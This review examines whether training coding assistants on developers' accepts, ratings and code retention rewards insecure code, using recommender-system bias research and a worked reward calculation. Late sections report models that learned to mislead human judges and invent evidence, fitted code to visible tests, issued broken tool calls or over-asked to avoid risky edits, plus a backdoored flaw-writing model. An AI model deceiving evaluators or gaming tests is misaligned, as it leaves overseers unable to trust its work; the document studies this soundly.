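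Later studies haven't settled how much assistants change the security of finished code. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) reports an experiment in which 159 freelance developers built a login system and a list of websites for each user. Their code was about equally secure whether they used free Gemini, paid Gemini or no AI. In the Java experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, Copilot helped people produce working code but not fully secure code.

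The effect of training on accepts depends on whether developers accept secure or insecure suggestions more often for the same request. They could accept the insecure ones more often even if the assistant didn't change the average security of their finished code.

Sandoval and colleagues' logs contain some of the data needed for this comparison. One common flaw in the C program was storing a pointer to an item's name instead of a copy of the name. If another part of the program later frees the memory holding the name, the pointer may lead to other data, which an attacker can sometimes exploit. The 24 assisted students whose final program had this flaw were shown 230 suggestions containing it and accepted 53 of them, or 23%.

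The 23% acceptance rate may not reflect caution, because the assistant made a suggestion whenever a student stopped typing for three quarters of a second, and people type past many such suggestions whatever they contain. The assistant showed one student 69 suggestions with the flaw, and the student accepted five. To interpret the 23%, we would need to know how often the same students accepted suggestions that copied the name safely. We would also need data on the students whose final programs didn't have the flaw, since they may have rejected it more often.

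Much of the variation in accepts may have little to do with the suggested code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to go to developers and projects that had accepted many before, and to appear after shorter stretches of code. Acceptance also varied with the editor version. The study looked at features of the developer, the project and the situation, so its results can't rule out that security matters too, but they suggest that an effect of security would be hard to find among so many other influences.

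### Ratings and edits

Developers' reasons for trusting or distrusting assistants suggest that they rarely give a thumbs-down because of a security flaw or name one in a written complaint. In a separate survey by Oh and colleagues, with 238 respondents, mostly students, 140 people explained why they distrusted tools that write whole snippets. Of these, 80% said the code was incorrect or didn't fit their needs. Only three people in the entire survey mentioned security as a reason for distrusting either of the two kinds of tool it covered. If people rate code for the same reasons, ratings mostly measure functional correctness.

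Perry and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the assistant to produce secure code. In the task about a permitted folder, people with insecure answers reported an average trust of 4.0 on a five-point scale, while people with secure answers reported 1.5. A company that used these scores as feedback would reward insecure answers more than secure ones. However, only about four people with the assistant solved that task securely. The message-signing task shows a similar gap, but only one person with the assistant solved it securely. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who already trust an assistant are more likely to copy its code without changing it.

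The edits developers make after accepting a suggestion look like a more promising signal of security. Perry and colleagues compared each final answer with the assistant's closest output and found that 87% of the secure answers differed from it substantially, so secure answers rarely came from suggestions used unchanged. A company that penalised suggestions in proportion to how much users rewrote them might have penalised some insecure code.

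But people edit for many reasons. Insecure answers ranged from near copies of the assistant's output to complete rewrites, so a large edit doesn't show that anyone removed a flaw. In Sandoval and colleagues' experiment, 20% of the flaws in assisted students' code were in suggestions that the students had modified, by changing things like variable names, without fixing the flaw. A company that treated such an edit as a correction would train the model on code that still had the flaw.

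Undoing an edit is a stronger rejection than changing it, but the test in which a password came back after an undo shows that a system can log a rejection without treating it as one. That test was about how editors build prompts, so it doesn't show how any company treats an undo in training.

### Code that stays in the project

Developers, their colleagues and their tools have more time to find a flaw in code that is kept. The largest relevant study is *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), which analysed about 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) by five coding assistants in 6,299 public GitHub projects. The researchers ran static analysers on the code before and after each commit, then checked whether the problems each commit introduced were still in the latest version.

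About 22.7% of the introduced problems were still in the code. The rate was almost the same for problems less than three months old (21.3%) and more than nine months old (22.8%). This is consistent with people either removing a problem soon or leaving it for a long time, though the older and newer commits came from different projects and tools.

The survival rate is weak evidence about security, because 89.3% of the introduced problems were matters of tidiness, such as unused variables, and only 4.7% concerned security. Problems may also disappear without being deliberately fixed, when developers rewrite or delete the surrounding code for other reasons. Comparing the problems added with those removed is more informative. The assistants' commits removed slightly more tidiness problems than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. Assistants, at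 least, seem more likely to clean up problems that are easy to recognise.

The same study describes two flaws that people did remove. In a Microsoft project called Data Formulator, Copilot wrote a database query that pasted in a table name supplied by the user. The query stayed open to SQL injection for several weeks, until the maintainer reorganised the code. In another project, Copilot turned on the same risky command option that Oh and colleagues used in their experiment, and a developer later noticed and removed it. A company measuring code retention would eventually have seen both removals. But if it measured within a week, it would probably have counted the injectable query as a success, and Composer's users send their feedback within an hour.

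*Will It Survive?* (2026) summarises several studies that compare how long agents' code and human code last. In one, Xia and Miller followed added lines in 182 projects and found that developers removed agents' code at about the same rate as human code. Agents' code needed more corrective maintenance, so a retention measure that counts only deleted lines would miss much of the repair work. None of the summarised results separates secure code from insecure code, so they don't show whether insecure AI-written code lasts longer than secure AI-written code, which is the comparison that matters for training.

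Reverts are even weaker evidence of security. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share later reverted did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code didn't cause widespread obvious breakage. But developers usually revert a change because it visibly broke something, and they don't revert one for a flaw they haven't noticed. When they do find a flaw, they often fix the affected line and keep the rest, which doesn't count as a revert. If each pull request was as likely as before to contain an unnoticed flaw, doubling the output would have doubled the number of these flaws without changing the revert rate.

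### Merged and rejected pull requests

A merge is the closest thing to an accept for an agent that submits pull requests. In *The Quiet Contributions*, Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) ran a static analyser on 4,762 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular Python projects and that maintainers had merged or closed without comment. They conclude that a pull request's effect on vulnerabilities doesn't influence whether maintainers accept it.

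Their data can't support such a firm conclusion. 98.5% of the pull requests left the number of detected vulnerabilities unchanged, so only about 70 could reveal a preference in either direction. Most of the sample also came from a single agent, OpenAI's Codex, and maintainers merged 95.7% of its pull requests. The study also excluded every pull request that drew a comment, but reviewers who reject code because of a vulnerability often say so in a comment.

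Results for security-related pull requests weakly suggest the opposite. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 675 of them. Among those by Cursor, the analyser found problems in 11.1% of the accepted ones and 20.0% of the rejected ones. Some of the groups are tiny, so the gap could easily be chance, but it is consistent with maintainers looking harder for flaws when a change is about security. Neither study compares secure and insecure solutions to the same request.

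### Developers who catch flaws

Some developers do check for security. Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, interviewed 27 software professionals and analysed 190 Reddit posts and comments. They found widespread mistrust of AI suggestions, which led people to check them much as they would a colleague's code. The interviewees averaged 14.6 years in the industry, and the researchers selected only people who dealt with security at least sometimes, so their accounts are closer to the best case than to typical use. Developers who check AI code like human code will also miss the flaws that human review misses.

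Researchers who watched professionals work saw less checking. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) combines interviews with coding sessions on security-relevant tasks. In the sessions, none of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first prompt, and two noticed, without prompting, a flaw that the instructions hadn't pointed out. Several others remembered catching flaws in AI suggestions at other times. So developers do sometimes reject suggestions for security reasons, but two in 14 is a low rate for professionals working on security-relevant tasks.

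Security expertise helps in some studies and not in others. In Perry and colleagues' SQL task, participants with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 25% for those without. In the encryption task, the figures were 9% and 22%. For signing messages and opening files, experience made almost no difference. These rates cover all outputs, so the experienced participants may simply have copied less code of every kind. In Oh and colleagues' study, security specialists did no better overall than other developers. Most of the specialists already knew about the flaws, but under time pressure they focused on making the code work.

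Lyu and colleagues conclude from their survey, which didn't test detection, that developers need both a security background and long experience to detect flaws reliably. They base this partly on junior developers making up 60% of those who had never noticed a leak of sensitive data into production code, compared with 36% of the whole sample. Some of those juniors may have missed such leaks, and others may not have encountered any.

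Security flaws can also cause errors that anyone would notice. Injectable SQL, for example, breaks on the apostrophe in O'Brien. In Oh and colleagues' no-tool group, the only developer who wrote safe SQL had changed the query several times to get rid of errors and said he had made it secure by accident. In the encryption task, though, wanting working code led two specialists to the insecure version.

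### Blind or biased?

None of these studies shows developers secure and insecure answers to the same request and compares how often they accept each. Without that comparison, the best one can do is work out what would tip the balance. Suppose developers accept a secure answer with probability $a$. Shown an insecure answer, a share $d$ of them notice the flaw and reject it. The rest accept it with probability $a + c$, where $c$ is the extra approval it gets for being convenient. The insecure answer then gets more approval if

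$$(1-d)(a+c) > a, \quad\text{which means}\quad c > \frac{a\,d}{1-d}$$

Suppose developers accept 30% of secure answers, and 12% of developers notice the flaw in an insecure one. Convenience then has to add only about four percentage points to the insecure answer's acceptance rate to outweigh the people who noticed. The 12% is the share of Lyu and colleagues' respondents who said they check security, and the share who notice a particular flaw could be higher or lower.

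Turning off the certificate check in the orders script should easily meet that threshold, because the secure version won't run right away. Where the insecure option removes an obstacle like this, accepts probably favour insecure code. The two specialists who took weak encryption to get past an error support this, and so does the fact that code that trusts every certificate is popular on Stack Overflow.

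Leaving out the check of the server's name is different, because it removes no obstacle. Nobody in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment included the check. With so few people noticing, even a small preference for shorter code would lead developers to accept the flawed version more often, but the difference could be too small to matter. Injectable SQL sometimes fails visibly, so developers might accept the secure version slightly more often, but that preference can't be strong if nine out of ten professionals will take an injectable snippet when a tool offers it.

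Most security flaws probably have almost no effect on accepts and ratings. Code retention should reflect flaws better, because any flaw that someone finds and removes within the measurement period raises $d$. How much better depends on the length of that period and on whether anyone runs a static analyser or reviews the code.

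## Why can training on clicks or accepts favour the wrong output?

Companies that run search engines, video apps and social networks trained their systems on users' clicks for years before anyone trained a coding model on accepts. Researchers who study these recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, have found several ways clicks can mislead a company about what people value. Some of these apply almost unchanged to code suggestions, but others fit badly because code differs from videos and posts.

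### Position and exposure

People tend to click on whatever comes first. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eyes while they searched Google. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more.

To check whether students favoured the top result simply because it was better, the researchers asked judges to rate the relevance of the results' descriptions and secretly swapped the top two results for some students. In Google's own order, when students clicked only one of the two, they chose the upper result 19 times out of 20 if it was more relevant, but chose the lower result only 2 times out of 7 if that one was more relevant. With the results swapped, they chose the more relevant lower result 7 times out of 17. Joachims and colleagues call this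 trust bias, because people seem to treat the ranking itself as a reason to click.

Those counts are small, but there is much more data for code. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an editor extension that shows completions from two models. Tab accepts the upper one and Shift+Tab the lower one. The extension puts them in random order, yet users chose the upper completion 86% of the time. They took a median of six seconds, which suggests that they weren't pressing Tab by reflex. As a rough estimate, if some votes always go to the upper completion and the rest depend only on the code, then only about 28% of votes depend on the code.

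Random order stops position bias from favouring either model. Most editors show only one suggestion, so the closest equivalent to the top position is being the suggestion shown. Users who accept whatever the assistant offers would accept `verify=False`, but they would have accepted the secure line too. Position bias therefore mostly makes accepts less informative about the code.

Exposure bias is harder to deal with. Users react only to what they see, and the system doesn't choose what to show at random. Statisticians call data "missing at random" if the chance that a value is missing depends only on recorded data. This condition fails if that chance depends on the missing value itself, as when people don't watch or rate films they expect to dislike. According to *Response Aware Model-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2012), recommender data can easily violate this condition.

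Suppose an assistant suggests the certificate path mainly in projects that already contain the certificate file, and `verify=False` elsewhere. Developers will often accept the secure line because they don't have to look anything up. Comparing the two acceptance rates would then suggest that developers like secure code, though the same people might reject it in a project without the file. In other circumstances, the log of accepted and rejected suggestions could make insecure code look more popular than it is. One attempt to correct this is inverse propensity weighting, which reweights the log by how likely each suggestion was to appear.

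It is also unclear what it means when a developer doesn't accept a completion. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts a completion as cancelled only if the developer presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor. Developers who keep typing may not have read it. If a company treats both cases as rejections, typing past a suggested security check counts against it as much as reading it and disagreeing.

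Joachims and colleagues found a partial remedy for position bias in search. If someone skips the second result and clicks on the third, they probably prefer the third to the second. Preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. A similar method could infer a preference when a developer dismisses a coding assistant's suggestion of a certificate path and accepts `verify=False` a moment later. That would be good evidence of what the developer wanted, with most of the position bias removed, but training on it would still make the code less secure.

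### Clicks that disappoint later

The judges in that study also rated the pages behind the search results. Clicks matched these ratings slightly less well than they matched the ratings of the descriptions, but the difference was not statistically significant. A difference in this direction makes sense, because the students had seen only the descriptions when they clicked.

On video and news sites, the gap can be much wider. *Clicks can be Cheating* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes what users see before a click, such as a title or caption, from what they find afterwards. An attractive title draws clicks regardless of the content, so a model that learns to predict clicks gives titles too much weight. It then recommends items with attractive titles and poor content more often, and these get more clicks as a result.

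In Wang and colleagues' TikTok data, only 39% of about 1.5 million clicks ended in a positive reaction, meaning that the user gave a thumbs-up, saved the video as a favourite or watched it to the end. On a news site, where they counted more than thirty seconds of reading as a positive reaction, the figure was 69%. Someone who closes a video halfway may have seen enough or been interrupted, so Wang and colleagues go too far when they describe the other clicks as ending in dislike.

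Training only on clicks that ended well lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by 11.7% on the TikTok data, probably because it left too few clicks to learn from. Wang and colleagues had more success with a model that estimates how much of an item's score comes from the title alone and subtracts that part. This model raised the same measure by 11.1% for TikTok and 7.5% for the news site.

Developers press Tab to accept code that looks right, and learn whether it works only after running it. Code that looks right and then crashes is like clickbait, and companies can catch it by recording what users delete or complain about. Wang and colleagues could likewise check their method against users' later reactions, but developers have no later reaction to most security flaws.

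Some accepts may not express approval even at the time. Developers may press Tab just to see whether a line works. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) argues that clicks often reflect uncertainty or dissatisfaction, and that platforms should aim for satisfaction that users won't regret. People can also like suggestions that don't improve their performance. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) cites an earlier finding by Quinn and Zhai that users often preferred typing with suggestions because it took less effort, even though it could be slower.

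### Choosing what you don't want

People also make choices they know are bad. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a social media user to a party guest who empties a bowl of chips while hoping the host will take it away. If the host concludes that the guest loves chips, the host will refill the bowl.

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive. If a post appeals to it, which happens with probability $p$, the user goes straight on to the next post. Otherwise "system 2", which thinks ahead, decides whether to stay. They treat system 2's preferences as what the user really wants.

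In this model, engagement can rise while the user's welfare falls, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose system 2 gets value from ten posts on average. Each of those posts is worth 1.2 to the user, and reading any post takes time worth 1. Without system 1, the user would leave after ten posts with a net gain of 2. System 1 adds $p/(1-p)$ further posts on average, which take just as long to read and are worth nothing. If $p$ is 0.5, the user reads 11 posts and gains 1. If the platform finds more tempting posts and $p$ rises to 0.8, the user reads 14 posts and loses 2. Engagement is up by 27%, but a user who can foresee the loss will stop visiting. This is how the model explains why some people use a platform heavily and then quit altogether.

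The platform in the model is trying to make users happy, but it goes wrong because it measures happiness by time spent. More engagement doesn't always leave users worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a party host, who can safely refill the salad bowl when guests empty it.

The model fits a developer who knows that `verify=False` is a bad idea but accepts it anyway to get a release out on time. The two security specialists in Oh and colleagues' experiment who took insecure code to get past an error were in a similar position. The model doesn't fit developers who leave out the server-name check because they have never heard of it, since reflection wouldn't change their choice unless someone told them about the check.

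### Engagement and stated preferences

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what a ranking system selects with what users say they want. For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the tweets and asked the user about each one, to find out whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

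Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent on a tweet. Twitter's own experiments found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Users rated the tweets it chose slightly higher overall than recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it chose lower than recent political tweets, by 0.18.

A small average improvement can hide a decline in one category. This matters for code because only a fraction of suggestions affect security. Cursor's 28% increase in Tab's accept rate would look much the same whether those suggestions had become better or worse.

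Asking people what they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets each user said they valued. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. The feed drew on only about twenty tweets per user, so a larger pool might have given a different result.

A 2026 study of the same platform, by then renamed X, suggests that the kind of engagement matters. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users about their values and used a language model to identify the values in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that X's ranking amplified had a slight negative correlation with them (−0.15).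 A replication found this negative correlation for Democrats but a slight positive one for Republicans.

Likes and reposts matched users' values well, but replies didn't, and X has reportedly given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts that annoy them, and that the ranking treats those replies as interest and shows those people more such posts. They haven't tested this explanation causally, and they had few replies to base it on. They recorded 961 reactions from 149 people, of which about 65 were replies if their overall figure of 6.8% applies.

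A follow-up message to a coding agent is ambiguous in the same way, since the developer may be pleased and want more or the agent may have broken something, although Cursor tracks dissatisfied follow-ups separately. Developers can accept code with one keystroke but give more thought to keeping it through a month of changes, so a company that gives more weight to retention is more likely to learn what they want on reflection.

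To measure the gap between quick and considered choices directly, researchers have to observe the same person making both. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gave people one minute with a mock feed of eight posts, and separately had them divide a budget of coins among the kinds of content they wanted to see. There appears to be no public study of this kind for coding, in which developers would accept suggestions under time pressure and later choose which ones they wanted in their codebase.

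### How code differs from posts

Clickbait is much less of a problem with code because developers can run it. Tests eliminate many suggestions that look good but don't work, and companies can use test results as a reward alongside users' reactions. But when the remaining suggestions all pass the tests, developers may give more weight to length and setup effort in choosing between them.

Security is also partly a matter of fact. The certificate check is either on or off, and a static analyser can detect which. For the flaws that such tools recognise, a company doesn't have to infer security from users' behaviour. Recommender companies have no comparable tool for measuring whether a tweet was worth reading or whether users spent their time well, and people can disagree about both.

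A less encouraging difference is that insecure code can hurt people other than the developer who accepts it. Someone who wastes an hour on social media mostly hurts themselves, but if an attacker intercepts the orders script's traffic, the victims may be customers who never saw the suggestion. A developer who understood the risk might still prefer the shortcut, so asking developers for their considered opinion wouldn't fully solve the problem. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences had a similar limitation, because it protected users from hostility better than it protected the people they disagreed with.

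Finally, a recommender chooses among items that other people have made, while a coding model writes its own, so it can change any detail that affects acceptance, including details no programmer would have thought to vary. Kleinberg and colleagues compare platforms with vast amounts of content to a host who could engineer each chip to make guests eat more, and the comparison fits a language model better than it fits a news feed.

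### A worked example

The simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues published for Tab makes it possible to calculate how much a small difference in acceptance could matter. They start from the aim of showing a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If developers accept a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

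$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Each extra percentage point of acceptance is therefore worth 0.01, whether it comes from better code or from less work for the developer.

All the other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose developers who need the orders script accept the secure variant 30% of the time and the insecure one 36% of the time, because the insecure one runs immediately. The average reward is 0.05 for the secure variant and 0.11 for the insecure one. Both are worth showing, but the insecure one's reward is more than twice as high.

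If the model were trained only to maximise this reward, it would end up always writing the insecure variant. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the pressure towards a single output comes from maximising average reward itself. Companies commonly oppose this pressure with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training objective is then

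$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained one, and $R(y)$ is the reward for output $y$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Making an output slightly more likely gains its reward but increases the penalty. At the best balance, shifting a little probability from one output to another no longer helps, and this happens when

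$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory and statistical physics, where it is called the Boltzmann distribution.

With two variants, training multiplies the odds of the insecure one by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is its advantage in reward. Suppose 40% of the starting model's suggestions for this request are insecure, so the odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. With an advantage of 0.06 and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds by $e^{0.6}$, or 1.82. The new odds are 1.21, so about 55% of suggestions are insecure. With $\beta = 0.05$, the share is about 69%.

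The table gives the insecure share after training for several acceptance rates. The secure variant's rate is 30% throughout.

| Acceptance of insecure variant | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 55% | 69% | 99.6% |
| 31% | 42% | 45% | 64% |
| 30% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 27% | 33% | 27% | 3% |

If the signal is blind, so that acceptance is equal, the share stays at 40% however weak the penalty is. But when the penalty is weak, a difference in acceptance of even one percentage point changes the share substantially. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that as $\beta$ shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model.

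The same sensitivity can work in favour of security. Suppose the 36% acceptance rate applies only to developers who don't notice the flaw, and one developer in six notices it and always rejects the insecure variant. The insecure variant's overall acceptance rate is then five-sixths of 36%, or 30%, and its advantage is gone. If one in four notices, the rate is 27%, and training makes the insecure variant less common. A fairly small group of careful developers could protect everyone else if the company trains on their data.

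### Fixes nobody asked for

If staying silent gets a reward of zero, a model trained to maximise reward learns to make a suggestion only when its expected reward is above zero. Suppose `verify=False` has been in the orders script for months, and the developer is working on something else nearby. The assistant could suggest replacing it with the certificate path, but the developer would have to stop and find the file, so perhaps only 20% of developers would accept. The expected reward is then −0.05, so the model learns not to offer the fix.

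A penalty for moving away from the starting model reduces this effect. If the model initially offers the fix half the time, it ends up offering it 38% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 27% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$. But the reward still doesn't account for the value of the fix. If one developer in five accepts it and closes a security hole, the other four developers' dismissals outweigh that accept.

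Jackson and colleagues chose the 25% threshold to illustrate the idea. Chitnis and colleagues, who work on autocomplete for ordinary text, reward a suggestion for the typing time it saves and penalise it for the time it takes to look at and read. With their default settings, a twenty-character suggestion is worth showing if the chance of acceptance is above roughly 8%. By that standard, the model should keep offering the security fix. Judging a change to a certificate check takes longer than reading the end of a word, so a sensible threshold for code is probably higher than 8%, but it could well be below 20%.

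It isn't clear how often real security fixes fall below such a threshold. The nearest evidence comes from code review, where AI tools comment on finished changes. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a security review tool that ran in two production lines for a week. Developers' acceptance of review comments remained low in one of them. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a much higher rate at the company Beko, where 73.8% of automated comments of all kinds were resolved. It also warns that people can close a comment, or even apply the suggested edit, without fixing the problem.

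It also cites a figure from Google, where programmers dealt with 7.5% of all reviewers' comments by applying an edit that a model suggested. That total includes any comments for which the model offered no edit, so the figure doesn't measure how often programmers accepted the edits they saw.

A model can learn to offer a fix in some projects and withhold it in others. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* found that acceptance depends partly on the developer and the project, and a model can infer some of this from the surrounding code and recent edits. Suppose developers accept the fix 40% of the time in carefully maintained projects and 10% of the time elsewhere. The expected rewards are 0.15 and −0.15, so the model learns to keep offering the fix only in the carefully maintained projects, although the others probably need it more. The company then no longer collects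 data on whether developers in those other projects would accept the fix, which is exposure bias again.

Zeta, the open model that Lyu and colleagues tested, often skipped other vulnerable queries after a developer had fixed one. This kind of suppression would produce that behaviour, but a model could also skip them because it never learned to recognise the flaw.

### What the result depends on

Training favours whichever variant developers accept more often for the same request. The six-point gap is a guess. The real gap may be larger for `verify=False` and far smaller for a missing name check, and for injectable SQL, developers could accept the secure variant slightly more often.

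The size of the effect also depends on how often the model wrote insecure code before training. If 1% of its suggestions were insecure at first, a six-point gap and $\beta = 0.05$ would raise that to about 3%, which is three times as many but still few. If a model almost always leaves out a check, training on accepts can hardly make it worse, but it can prevent improvement.

Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion. Jackson and colleagues don't say how, but if longer accepted suggestions get a higher reward, as in Chitnis and colleagues' formula, this could favour secure code. With that formula's default values, a secure suggestion accepted 30% of the time would get the same reward as an insecure one accepted 36% of the time if the secure one were about 27% longer. Checking the server's name could easily add that much to a short routine.

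The formula with $\beta$ describes where training would end if it ran to completion and the model could adjust each kind of output separately. Real training may stop well before that. Cursor's post doesn't mention a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the values of $\beta$ here only illustrate a range. A penalty limits change only relative to its reference model, so if a company retrains repeatedly and uses the latest version as the reference each time, the model could drift further than the table suggests.

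The difference also has to be detectable in noisy data. For a six-point gap to be twice its standard error, a company would need to show each variant about 500 times in comparable situations. A one-point gap would require about 17,000. Tab handles hundreds of millions of requests a day, so it could reach either number for common kinds of code. For a rare library, there might be too little data to detect the gap, though the model could still apply a general preference for short code that it learned elsewhere.

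The example also leaves out any reward for security. Subtracting only 0.06 from the reward for each insecure suggestion would cancel the advantage. If an automatic checker detected only half of the insecure suggestions, the company would have to subtract 0.12 for each one the checker caught. No penalty would help with flaws that the checker never detects.

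## What happened when models were trained on user approval?

Nobody has measured the six-point gap in that example for real code. Several research groups and companies have trained or selected models using user approval, or a stand-in for it, and reported what changed. Most of them measured whether code worked or whether users were pleased, so their results apply to security only by analogy. The only one that counted insecure code used ratings from a simulated attacker.

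### Choosing code by predicted acceptance

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, came close to testing acceptance as a reward for code. They collected two weeks of logs from 535 people at Microsoft who wrote Python with Copilot, covering about 169,000 suggestions, and trained a model to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. They built it mainly to hide suggestions that programmers would probably reject. On logs it hadn't seen, it could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, about 95% of which programmers had rejected. GitHub later put a minimal version of this filter into Copilot.

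The predictor also gives a rough idea of how much acceptance depends on the code. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, it picked out the accepted one nearly 80% of the time, compared with 63% when it had no information about the suggestion. Acceptance therefore depends partly on the code and partly on things that logs don't record. In a smaller set of sessions, 21 programmers had labelled what they were doing at each moment, such as thinking or reading documentation. Adding those labels raised prediction accuracy from 62% to 84%.

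At the end of the paper, the researchers used predicted acceptance to choose between suggestions. They took 164 short Python problems with known solutions and cut each solution off at every possible point. A version of the predictor given only the code then chose the version it rated most likely to be accepted by programmers. The ideal choice was the full solution. But when the file already contained the first line or more, the chosen version ended within the first fifth of the solution in over 60 of the 164 problems, compared with about 33 for random choice. In at least 40 problems, the chosen version was a single token, which could be just the word `return`.

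Mozannar and colleagues had expected this, because the first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole suggestion. If each line suits the developer 90% of the time, independently of the others, a one-line suggestion is right 90% of the time but a seven-line suggestion only 48% of the time. A company that rewards accepted suggestions would therefore prefer the single line, while one that rewards accepted lines would prefer the longer suggestion, which yields 3.3 accepted lines on average instead of 0.9. This helps explain why GitHub began measuring how many suggested characters developers accept and keep.

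The test has two weaknesses as evidence about security. The predictor was trained only on suggestions Copilot had shown, so it may reflect some of Copilot's tendencies. And every candidate was the beginning of the same correct solution, so a shorter one stopped earlier but skipped nothing up to that point. A developer who accepts the first line can still get the certificate check in the next suggestion. A preference for shorter code would do more harm if it also applied to finished routines, where the shorter one may lack a check, but Mozannar and colleagues didn't compare those.

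### Programs that pass the tests people write

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), trained a code model using a stand-in for human approval. In a pilot study, people judging a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). The program's actual correctness correlated less strongly with human verdicts (0.49).

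Ten students with Python experience then judged programs that the model wrote for 250 problems before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs written after training, but the share of correct programs barely rose. Their verdicts were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3% for the programs written before training. On problems that the model got wrong both times, they approved 18.3 percentage points more of the programs written after training.

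The trained model made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. It had apparently learned to avoid the errors that simple tests catch, but it still made others. This suggests that training on accepts could leave the number of security flaws unchanged while removing the crashes and clumsy mistakes that make a developer look more closely at the code. Counting vulnerabilities would not reveal this danger.

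Wen and colleagues measured correctness, and one of their findings may not apply to models trained on whether developers accept their code. The trained model's programs were harder to read, but the reward did not depend on readability. Developers who accept code because it looks clean would probably train a model to write more readable code.

The researchers also trained a model on real people's preferences, though for answering questions about long texts. Its reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. After training, the share of its answers that people approved rose by 9.4 percentage points, but again correctness improved little. In this part of the study, models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

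Wen and colleagues then tested a method for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs on a secret cue, but it did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own models. A company therefore can't assume that a detector for planted flaws will find flaws that a model picked up through ordinary training.

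The models in that study were small and are now old, but newer ones still exploit weak tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that when one of Alibaba's language models was rewarded based on tests, it fitted its code to the tests it could see in 30% of attempts. The team added a check on task quality and monitoring for known tricks, such as looking up the original fix. The share of benchmark tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share solved properly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. Developers can evidently train out much of this behaviour once they know what to look for.

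### Reward hacks at Cursor and GitHub

Cursor's Composer learned to issue broken tool calls (invalid requests to read a file, run a command or change code) because Jackson and colleagues had discarded every training example that contained one. When Composer attempted a hard task with valid calls and failed, training made that attempt less likely, but it did not make broken calls less likely. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

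Composer avoided risky edits by asking questions, which was a subtler problem because asking is often the right thing to do. The reward never penalised the model for asking too many questions, so the engineers changed it to stabilise the editing rate.

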